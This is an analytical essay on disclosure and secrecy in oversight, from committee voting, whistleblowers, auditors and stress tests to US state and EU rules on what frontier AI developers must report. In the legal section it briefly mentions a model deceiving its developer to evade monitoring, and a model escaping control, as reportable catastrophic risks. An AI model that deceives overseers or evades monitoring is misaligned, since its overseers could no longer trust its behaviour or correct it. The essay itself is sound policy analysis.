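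An uninformed committee member can sometimes help most by abstaining. Suppose one of three members knows the answer and votes for it. If the other two guess, a quarter of the time they will both be wrong and outvote him. If they abstain, the committee is always right. But abstaining in public looks like an admission of ignorance, so public voting encourages them to vote. Public voting has a better effect on a competent member, who may follow his private interest when votes are secret but looks incompetent if people see him vote for the wrong option.

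Mattozzi and Nakaguma find that public voting leads to better decisions when members' biases are large, and secret voting leads to better decisions when they are small. When biases are small, competent members vote correctly even in secret, and publicity mainly discourages less competent members from abstaining.

Their laboratory experiment supported both halves of the argument. Informed participants voted correctly more often under the "public" rule when biases were large, and uninformed participants abstained more often under the "secret" rule when biases were small. But the two rules differed only in how much participants earned for a correct vote, and this payment stood in for reputation. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to such a reward, but it doesn't show that a real audience provides one. Some informed participants also voted correctly when following their bias would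 have earned them more.

In this model, members already have their biases. If an outsider can create biases by paying for votes, public voting may have the opposite effect, because he can check how the members he paid voted.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held a nearly word-for-word transcript of every meeting. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

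Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this surprise to study how officials talk when they know others will read what they say. Prat is the same Andrea Prat whose model predicts conformity. The researchers compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, following the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a computer program to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics, such as inflation and trade.

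They looked separately at two parts of each meeting. Members first describe the state of the economy, which they have prepared for, and then discuss what to do about interest rates, mostly in response to the chairman's proposal. After the change, members spoke 30 per cent more words and used 45 per cent more numbers in this second discussion, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. They were apparently reading out longer prepared remarks and debating less.

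Other things also changed in the 1990s, including the economy and the way staff edited the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones, because newer members had more reputation to gain or lose. They report the differences for members with 20 fewer years of experience in the Federal Reserve, as a share of the average before the change.

When describing the economy, newer members increased their use of numbers by about half relative to experienced colleagues, and they raised a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues see this as a "discipline" effect, in which publicity made members prepare more thoroughly. The conformity effect appeared in the policy discussion. Newer members used more numbers there too, but their statements fell by a third and their questions by half relative to those of experienced colleagues. They also covered fewer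 topics and used language less typical of members who disagree with the chairman. It was unclear from theory beforehand whether publicity would make them conform, because in some models officials who know their own ability become more contrarian to show it off.

The evidence for both effects has weaknesses. The researchers tested their results by pretending that the change had happened in 1990, and found almost no significant effects. But newer members' use of numbers to describe the economy rose about as much after the false date as after the real one, though not significantly, so some of the apparent discipline may be chance. The researchers also used a statistical model to predict disagreement from the topics members discussed. When they instead used an earlier hand-coded record of members' disagreements with Greenspan, the difference between newer and experienced members was not significant.

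To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence. They counted a member as influential if colleagues later discussed the topics that member had raised, in the same meeting or the next. Newer members became more influential after the change, including with Greenspan. The researchers infer that these members' remarks had become more informative overall, and that discipline therefore mattered at least as much as conformity.

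That inference is reasonable but indirect. Colleagues may take up a topic because it is easy to discuss, not only because it is important, and the study did not measure whether interest-rate decisions improved. It does show that conformity and better preparation can occur together. Experiments like Fehrler and Hughes's cannot detect this because their participants have no way to prepare.

### Names, votes, reasons and results

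Anonymity protects officials from outsiders and removes the pressure to impress the public, but it also removes one reason to prepare, because anonymous officials have no public reputation. As a compromise, a committee can name its members but conceal their votes, which gives them a shared reputation. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, members who could only look good together pooled what they knew. But a lazy or corrupt member can hide behind the others.

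The case for publishing votes is strongest when members have strong private interests and people can eventually tell which option was right. It is weaker when most members are honest but unsure, because they need to be free to abstain, change their minds or defer to someone who knows more. The voting rule matters too, because when change requires unanimity, publicity that makes members stick to their first opinions will favour the status quo.

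Disclosing the reasons for a decision can mean publishing the discussion before it, the explanation given afterwards, or both. More than thirty countries had freedom-of-information laws when Prat wrote, and many of them exempted documents from before a decision. The Federal Reserve study gives some support for this exemption, because publicity seems to have improved what members prepared but harmed the exchanges between them. A committee could publish its members' evidence and a written explanation of its decision while keeping the debate private. But none of these studies tested that combination, and officials who have to explain their decisions in public may avoid good ones that are hard to explain.

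Results are usually the safest thing to publish, apart from the cases described by Li and by Fox and Van Weelden. But results alone are often not enough to catch a dishonest official, as the dues collector's case showed. Under Prat's argument, the association has little reason to hide the collector's actions, because collecting dues takes honesty more than expert judgement and, unlike a central banker choosing an interest rate, she cannot make herself look better by ignoring what she knows.

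## Who receives the information

Suppose the association hides the collector's name from its members but lets the board see everything she does. The board could still catch her stealing, and members could not threaten her. Anonymous juries rely on a similar division, and some AI laws now have developers file certain reports only with a regulator. Confidential reporting may provide the benefit of disclosure without the danger, but it depends heavily on the overseer. The board has to learn about thefts it cannot see for itself and then act on them. When the accounts are public, outsiders can help with both.

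### Informants

The board's best source is probably someone who works beside the collector, such as an assistant who sees the money come in. But the collector then has a reason to threaten him. Promising to keep his report secret won't protect him if the board investigates only when he reports, because any investigation reveals that he reported.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an overseer who relies on an informant to report whether an official is misbehaving. The official can credibly threaten to punish the informant if the overseer steps in, so an overseer who responds too readily to reports stops receiving them. The remedy is to weaken the link between reports and action by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes ignoring one.

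Suppose the assistant values reporting a theft at 10, because it clears his conscience whatever the board then does. The collector warns him that if the board ever investigates her, she will have him dismissed, which he would count as a loss of 20. If the board investigates every report and does nothing without one, reporting is sure to get him dismissed, so he stays quiet and she never has to carry out her threat.

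Now let the board investigate with probability *s₁* after a report and *s₀* without one. Reporting raises his chance of dismissal only by the difference between the two, so he reports if

(s₁ − s₀) × 20 < 10

He reports only if a report raises the probability that the board investigates by less than one half. If the board investigates 60 per cent of the time after a report and 20 per cent of the time without one, his average loss from reporting is 8, and he reports.

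The drawback is that much effort is misdirected. The table shows the results of applying four rules to 100 associations, ten of which have a collector who steals. These results assume that every assistant faces the same threat and that none makes a false report.

| When the board investigates | Do assistants report thefts? | Thieves investigated | Honest collectors investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
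| After every report, never otherwise | No | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of the time after a report, 20% without | Yes | 6 | 18 |
| Always after a report, 60% without | Yes | 10 | 54 |
| 24% of the time, ignoring reports | Makes no difference | 2.4 | 21.6 |

If assistants had nothing to fear, the board could follow up every report and find all ten thieves without investigating anyone else. Under the 60 and 20 per cent rule, only one investigation in four finds a thief, and four thieves escape even though somebody reported them. The board still finds six, which is two and a half times as many as the same number of random audits would find. It could follow up every report and protect its informants equally well, but it would have to investigate another 36 honest collectors.

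Random investigations also make threats riskier for the person making them. A collector who could do 30 units of harm would still silence her assistant under the 60 and 20 per cent rule. But she would be investigated one time in five even if the assistant kept quiet, and would then have to either punish the assistant anyway or reveal that her threat was a bluff.

The protection is only partial. If the collector thinks that half of all assistants would report her, an investigation under that rule makes her 75 per cent sure that hers did. The more harm she can do, the less the board can base its decisions on reports. If she could do 1,000 units of harm, the two probabilities would have to be within one percentage point of each other, which is almost the same as auditing at random. The board also has to follow its rule even when that means not acting on a believable report, which few boards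 would find easy.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried a version of the idea in Bangladesh in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They surveyed garment workers by phone about harassment, and for some workers the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so anyone who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it. Reporting of physical harassment rose by 290 per cent and of sexual harassment by 271 per cent. The researchers could correct for the false complaints when they estimated totals, but an employer could not tell whether any single complaint against a manager was real.

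Waiting until several people have complained, which might seem a simpler way to protect each of them, can make their reports almost worthless as evidence and leave offences frequent. Pei and Strulovici (2020) find this in the preliminary model of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* when the punishment is severe. In the model, witnesses risk retaliation, and a court adds up the accusations to judge whether the defendant committed at least one offence, without deciding which. An offender who fears several accusations avoids wronging many people at once, so a person he has wronged has reason to think that the others have nothing to report. She expects to accuse him alone, fail, and suffer retaliation.

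### Posting about bribes

Reports can also be published without revealing who made them. I Paid a Bribe, a website that began in India in 2010 and has since spread to other countries, lets people post anonymously about bribes that officials have demanded. Its effect on corruption is hard to measure because the site opened to the whole country at once and nobody has good figures for bribery before or after. In *I paid a bribe*, Ryvkin, Serra and Tremewan (2017) therefore built a small version of the site in a laboratory, with 336 students at Florida State University.

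Each session had seven officials and seven citizens, and every citizen needed a licence. An official could demand a bribe of up to 50 units on top of the fee. A citizen who thought the bribe too high could pay 5 units to see the bribe demanded at another office. In some sessions people could also post on a shared board, and nothing stopped them from lying.

| Board | Average bribe demanded | Average bribe paid | False posts by citizens | False posts by officials |
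|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Citizens post; posts name the office | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6% | – |
| Everyone posts; posts name the office | 10.4 | 7.3 | 5% | 54% |
| Everyone posts; posts omit the office | 10.2 | 7.4 | 12% | 93% |

The last board, which imitates the real website, did not reliably reduce bribes. The board that only citizens could use cut the average demand by more than a third and the average payment by almost half, although only about half of the citizens posted in a given round. Ryvkin and colleagues conclude that posts should name the office and that only citizens should be able to make them. The evidence for excluding officials is clearer than the evidence for naming the office, because naming it made no significant difference when officials could post, and the experiment had no board where only citizens posted and the office stayed hidden. Naming the office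 still makes sense, because a citizen can't use a post to find a cheaper office if the post doesn't identify it.

Officials posted more often than citizens when they had the chance, and most of those who lied did so about both their own offices and other people's. Officials who demanded large bribes lied more. The researchers counted every official's post about someone else's office as false because the official could not know what that office charged, so a few of these posts may have been correct by luck.

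Most citizens in the experiment were honest, but they had little to gain by lying, and the experiment gave them no reason to hold a grudge against a particular official. A real member who owed the association money would have more reason to invent a bribe. The few citizens who did lie posted bribes well above the true average.

Nobody in the experiment punished a corrupt official. The board worked mainly by helping citizens go to a different office, though some officials may also have been ashamed. It would do much less where only one office issues the licence. The citizens also didn't have to fear retaliation. A real official who saw three people in a morning could make a good guess at which of them posted about her, and the details that make a post useful to other citizens would make guessing easier.

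A real website would also need a way to keep officials from posing as citizens. A licensing authority could, for example, give each applicant a code that allowed one post. Staff there might then be able to tell which applicant wrote each post, even though the public could not.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

An overseer that cannot inspect everything often relies on private auditors, and the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that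 price, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

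Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, and the new arrangements cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

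The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the highest readings lowered the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the rules before.

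The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when those payments began. The other changes would be weak alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting work despite the spot checks. If auditors received a generous flat fee without any checks, they could keep the fee and take bribes as well.

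The audit reports went to the plant and the regulator, so the improvement apparently did not depend on the public reading them. In that respect the experiment is some of the best evidence for confidential reporting. But the plants had reason to fear truthful reports, because the regulator had ordered water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. The researchers also raised the money to pay the auditors, and a permanent scheme would need a levy or other funding that the plants could not withhold.

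### Published stress tests

Bank regulators publish much more. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. This estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve publishes the results of this "stress test" for each bank.

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, show how publishing information can do harm even if nobody misuses it. In their model, a bank protects itself by selling a risky asset for cash, and buyers pay what they expect the asset to be worth. Suppose 100 banks each need to raise 100 in cash. If 85 have assets worth 110 and 15 have assets worth 60, buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay 102.5, and every bank raises enough. If the regulator publishes the value of each bank's asset, the 15 weak banks can raise only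 60 each.

In a worse year, disclosing nothing no longer works. If 25 banks are weak, buyers will pay only 97.5 and all 100 banks fall short. Full disclosure would rescue the 75 strong ones. The regulator can do better by publishing only a list of banks that pass, with all the strong banks and 18 of the weak ones on it. Assets from that group are worth just over 100 on average, so 93 banks raise enough. Buyers know that the list includes some weak banks and pay accordingly, so they aren't cheated.

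A strong bank that knew its own value might refuse to sell at the group's price, in which case the regulator may need more than two grades. The model also takes the quality of the banks as given, so it leaves out the main argument for publishing results, which is that bankers will take fewer risks if investors can see them. A regulator that used a vague list to hide its failure to supervise weak banks would look the same as one that was preventing a panic.

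The recent dispute in the United States is about whether to publish the stress test itself. The largest banks had long wanted to see the models behind their results, and according to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit over the opaque models spurred the Federal Reserve to act. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting public comments. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the banks' current capital requirements until 2027 so that the next ones could reflect those comments.

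*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the governors approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one. The rules require the central bank to consult the public each year on its imaginary recessions and on any important change to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. The Federal Reserve (2026) presented the rules as a way to make the test more accountable and capital requirements less volatile. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian outlet TNOnline, gives the central bank's estimate that year-to-year swings in the requirements will fall by about half. It also reports that Michael Barr, a governor who opposed the rules, thinks they will significantly weaken the test and leave regulators relying on a test that lacks credibility.

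A bank that can study the model, not just see its result, can buy whatever assets the model makes look safer than they are. Officials in the Indonesian villages Olken studied may have done something similar when they turned to hiring relatives, which the auditors did not check. But Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find that banks that don't know the model may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing, and conclude that revealing part of the model can sometimes be best. Under the new rules, banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. That makes it harder to prepare for one shock while neglecting the other, but the public will be able to comment on the scenarios in advance.

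### Private grades for nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The companies' chief executives see one another's grades, but the public does not. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

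Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies took this seriously because another serious accident at any plant could turn the country against all of them. Each therefore had a strong interest in how well the others ran their plants. They also had little reason to exploit another company's bad grade, since most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. A bank, by contrast, may suffer in a general panic but can also win business from a competitor that people have stopped trusting.

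Secrecy encourages staff to speak frankly to inspectors and companies to report their mistakes. In 1992 an American appeals court let the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, withhold safety reports that the institute had given it voluntarily, so as not to discourage companies from sharing such information.

Emergency shutdowns at American plants became much rarer over the 1980s and 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed, because the commission had tightened its regulation after the accident and operators were gaining experience. The commission also inspects the plants itself and publishes its findings, so the institute's secret grades have never been the only check. That outside check mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the institute had criticised management in private for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987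 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company's directors much harder, and the two most senior executives left.

### When the overseer cannot be trusted

An overseer may come to serve the people it is supposed to watch, a problem known as regulatory capture. Confidentiality makes capture easier, because a wrongdoer has fewer people to win over and outsiders can't see when the overseer does nothing. Capture may happen without a bribe, if an inspector hopes for a job in the industry or comes to like the people he inspects. An overseer can also be idle. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator barely looked at the audits it received, and industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports.

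A second check can make a corrupt deal unprofitable without making the information public. Take a collector who will lose 5,000 dollars if the board acts on a report, and a board member who could bury it but would lose a job worth 20,000 dollars if anyone found out. Let *k* be the probability that an outside auditor reopens the case and exposes them both. The collector will pay at most 5,000 × (1 − *k*) for his help, because with probability *k* she loses the 5,000 anyway. He expects to lose 20,000 × *k*. No bribe can satisfy both of them if

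20,000k > 5,000(1 − k), or k > 1/5

Checking slightly more than one case in five would therefore be enough. Engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the readings. A real regulator would have to work out the rate from its own penalties and salaries. The calculation also assumes that the second auditor is honest. If the collector could bribe him too, the association would need someone from outside who did not owe his job to the board.

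The method that protects informants makes capture harder to notice. If the board's policy is to ignore four reports in ten, a board member who buries one about a friend can claim that he was following the policy. One remedy is to decide each case by a lottery that the board cannot influence, and to record the draw. Another is to publish only totals. A board that followed the policy would investigate two or fewer out of ten reports only about 1 per cent of the time. Totals will not expose a board that meets its target overall but spares its friends, so an outside auditor still needs to see individual cases. Small totals can also give informants away, especially if the association has only one assistant.

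Secrecy can also end once the danger has passed, as it did for the World Health Organization's pandemic advisers. The same approach could let historians or a later board read old reports and see which ones the earlier board ignored. Delayed disclosure suits an overseer who fears for its reputation better than an informant who will always live in the same village as the official.

Disclosure can help an industry influence its regulator. Large banks have money at stake in the details of the stress-test models and can pay experts to study them, while few members of the public will read the documentation. Most of the comments in an open consultation may therefore come from the banks. The regulator can publish what the banks ask for and why it agreed or refused, so others can at least see whose advice it took.

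## What frontier AI developers must disclose

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to publish some facts about each model they release and to report others confidentially to a state agency. The European Union relies more on confidential reports. None of the four jurisdictions requires developers to publish the full results of their safety evaluations.

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence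 Safety Measures Act* both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties in Illinois, including yearly audits, begin in 2028.

### Which developers and which risks

All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large ones must also publish a "framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In their transparency report for each new model, they must also summarise their assessments under that framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

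A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Extortion is one of the listed crimes. A developer doesn't have to report tests showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because the advice would hurt people one at a time.

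Developers also have considerable control over what they assess. The duty covers only assessments that a company makes under its own framework, and the states let the company decide the framework's details. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final vote, calls this a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

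### A summary of results is not the results

Suppose a developer gives its model 40 hacking tasks. The model completes 6 with its safeguards on, 15 with them off, and 28 with them off and ten attempts at each task. If the developer had to publish the results, readers would see all three figures and the conditions of each test. A developer required to publish only a summary might report just that the model stayed below the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. That could be true, but readers would not learn how close the model came to the threshold or how it compared with another company's model.

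The state laws limit what a summary can leave out, because they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose threshold was 25 tasks would take a legal risk by mentioning only the 6. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the other figures exist. Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to verify. The format helps people compare what companies publish but doesn't reveal what they omit.

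SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law dropped that bill's requirements for testing disclosure and yearly independent audits. Developers can still publish more than the law requires, and they may include the required summaries in a longer system card.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to disclose more to the regulator but less to the public. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. Providers must evaluate these models and record the results in detail. The European Commission's AI Office can request the record, but the Act does not require providers to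 publish it.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. The code adds a commitment to send the AI Office a report on each model. Signatories also agree to publish a summary of that report, but only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The table compares the rules for the companies with the most duties under each law.

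| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Results the public sees | Summary for each new model | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | None under the Act; sometimes a summary under the code |
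| What the regulator receives | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full results on request; under the code, a report on each model |
| What developers may redact from published documents | Trade secrets; anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law forbids them to publish | Same | Same | Under the code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
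| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, by a firm the developer hires | None under the Act; the code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who decides what to redact

In all three states, the developer decides what to redact, and no regulator has to approve the redactions first. The developer must describe and justify each one as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Because it has a stake in the decision, it may treat an embarrassing result as a trade secret. If the attorney general later sues, the original may show whether the redaction was justified, but someone has to become suspicious within those five years.

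New York could tighten its disclosure requirements without a new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting and publication requirements.

Illinois goes further by giving an auditor access to the unredacted documents. But the developer redacts the auditor's report before publishing it, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected that these agencies might sometimes obtain an unredacted report, because it exempted any they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but it did not guarantee them access to one.

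### What happens to confidential filings

Developers use their models internally, sometimes long before they release them. Under California's law, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

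The Office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. The California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that releasing the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. But it did not require the Office to read the summaries or act on them, even if one describes a serious danger. The Office must review reports of critical safety incidents and, from 2027, publish anonymised totals every year, but neither duty covers the summaries. The clause that lets state officials pass reports on to legislators and other agencies does not mention them either.

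New York gives its office a larger role. Any alternative filing schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.

Incident reports are unlikely to reveal evaluation results. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, with a 24-hour limit if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the definition covers only incidents that cause actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

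The pollution audits in Gujarat worked without publication because plants feared the regulator's penalties. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot impose penalties under SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the law does not specify how he would learn of a misleading internal-use summary.

### Employees who report a danger

Employees are one source of disclosure. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

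The protection does not cover telling a journalist. The list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which holds the company's filings, although the Illinois General Assembly included that state's emergency agency on the equivalent list. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but an engineer on another team who notices a danger that breaks no law may have little protection. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

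An employee who sues in California only has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop punishing her while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

These rules address the problem that Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe. In the earlier example, the association's assistant valued reporting a theft at 10 and his job at 20. Let *w* be the share of his loss that he expects to recover in court. Even if the board investigates every report and nothing else, he will now report if

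20(1 − w) < 10

which holds when *w* is more than one half. The board then doesn't need to investigate honest collectors at random to protect him. But many people would hesitate to count on winning a lawsuit against an employer with far more money, and other AI companies may not want to hire someone who has sued one.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, though anonymity may do little to hide an employee's identity if only four people ran the evaluation in question. The company must update the employee who made the report every month and show the reports to its directors every quarter, excluding any director a report accuses.

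### Penalties

The California Legislature capped penalties at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The cap equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer. Frontier developers below that threshold must publish basic transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

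Suppose a bad test result would delay a release and cost the company $20 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter the company from concealing the result, even if the state were certain to find out. Deterrence would require at least another $19 million in losses from other sources, such as lost customers, lawsuits or penalties for further violations. Publicity can cause some of these losses, so it matters more when the legal penalty is small. For the same company, the European maximum penalty of 3 per cent of turnover would be at least $15 million.

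### Proposals that are not yet law

The federal government has no equivalent law and has tried to restrain the states. President Trump's December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with getting several states, including Colorado and Texas, to repeal or narrow legislation, but the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

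In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", which would turn much of the three states' approach into federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a growing consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

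### The developer as the official

The argument about officials can apply to AI, with the developer in the dues collector's place. The developer decides whether a model is safe enough for everyone else to live with, and it can profit by hiding a bad result, much as the dues collector can profit by hiding a theft. Its employees, outside evaluators and users are like the members who might notice something wrong, and the attorney general is like the board. On this view, the case for disclosure is strong because the developer has a large stake in the decision, and Zamir and Engel reject anonymity for officials in that position.

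A developer can hardly be anonymous, because everyone knows which company made a model. A law can hide only the company's staff, its evaluators or their findings. In New York and Illinois, large developers must already give the state the names of people who will answer its questions, but the state leaves those contact details out of its published list of developers, so an angry member of the public doesn't know whom to call. Engel and Zamir's experiment might be relevant only to hiding the findings, and even there the comparison is weak.

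Citizens in the experiment always knew when an official had stolen their tax, but an AI model's users cannot tell what its developer found in testing. The developer writes the summary of the results itself, and only employees and evaluators can compare the two. The reporting rate in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone would expose a misleading summary.

Disclosure can also protect a developer from threats, whereas it makes an official vulnerable by revealing her name. An outsider who learns of a damaging result that a developer has kept secret may demand money not to reveal it. Publishing the result removes that threat, since nobody will pay to hide what is already public. Publication could still do harm by showing criminals what a model can do, but that would be a misuse of the findings rather than pressure on the developer.

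### The evaluator as the official

The institutional argument about threats and bribes fits frontier AI better if the evaluator is the official and the developer is the party whose case she handles. She judges the developer's model on the public's behalf. The developer may reward her with more work if she is lenient, or end her access to its models if she isn't.

Illinois will create many such relationships, because from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check whether it complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators later removed the requirement. The 2030 date was meant to give the new auditing industry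 time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

In Illinois, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's findings. But the developer can still hire another firm the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for four more years. If the developer would switch firms over a critical report, publishing one would cost the auditor $2 million in future fees, even if the developer paid this year's fee in full. Illinois has not adopted the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, such as random assignment and payment from a central fund. Its auditors also do not have to repeat any of the developer's safety tests.

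Outside evaluators are more exposed in the other two states. A developer there has to report only how far third parties were involved, so it could drop its most critical evaluator and still truthfully report next time that outsiders had tested the model. SB 53 protects a developer's employees from retaliation, but not the staff of an outside evaluator. Signatories to the EU's code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model under the code and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, including not using the findings to threaten anyone.

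The comparison is also limited because the tax official in the experiment could penalise an evader herself, while an evaluator can usually only report what she found and hope that somebody acts. In that respect the evaluator is closer to the association's assistant. If the attorney general opens an investigation soon after the evaluator finishes her work, the developer will have a good idea who prompted it.

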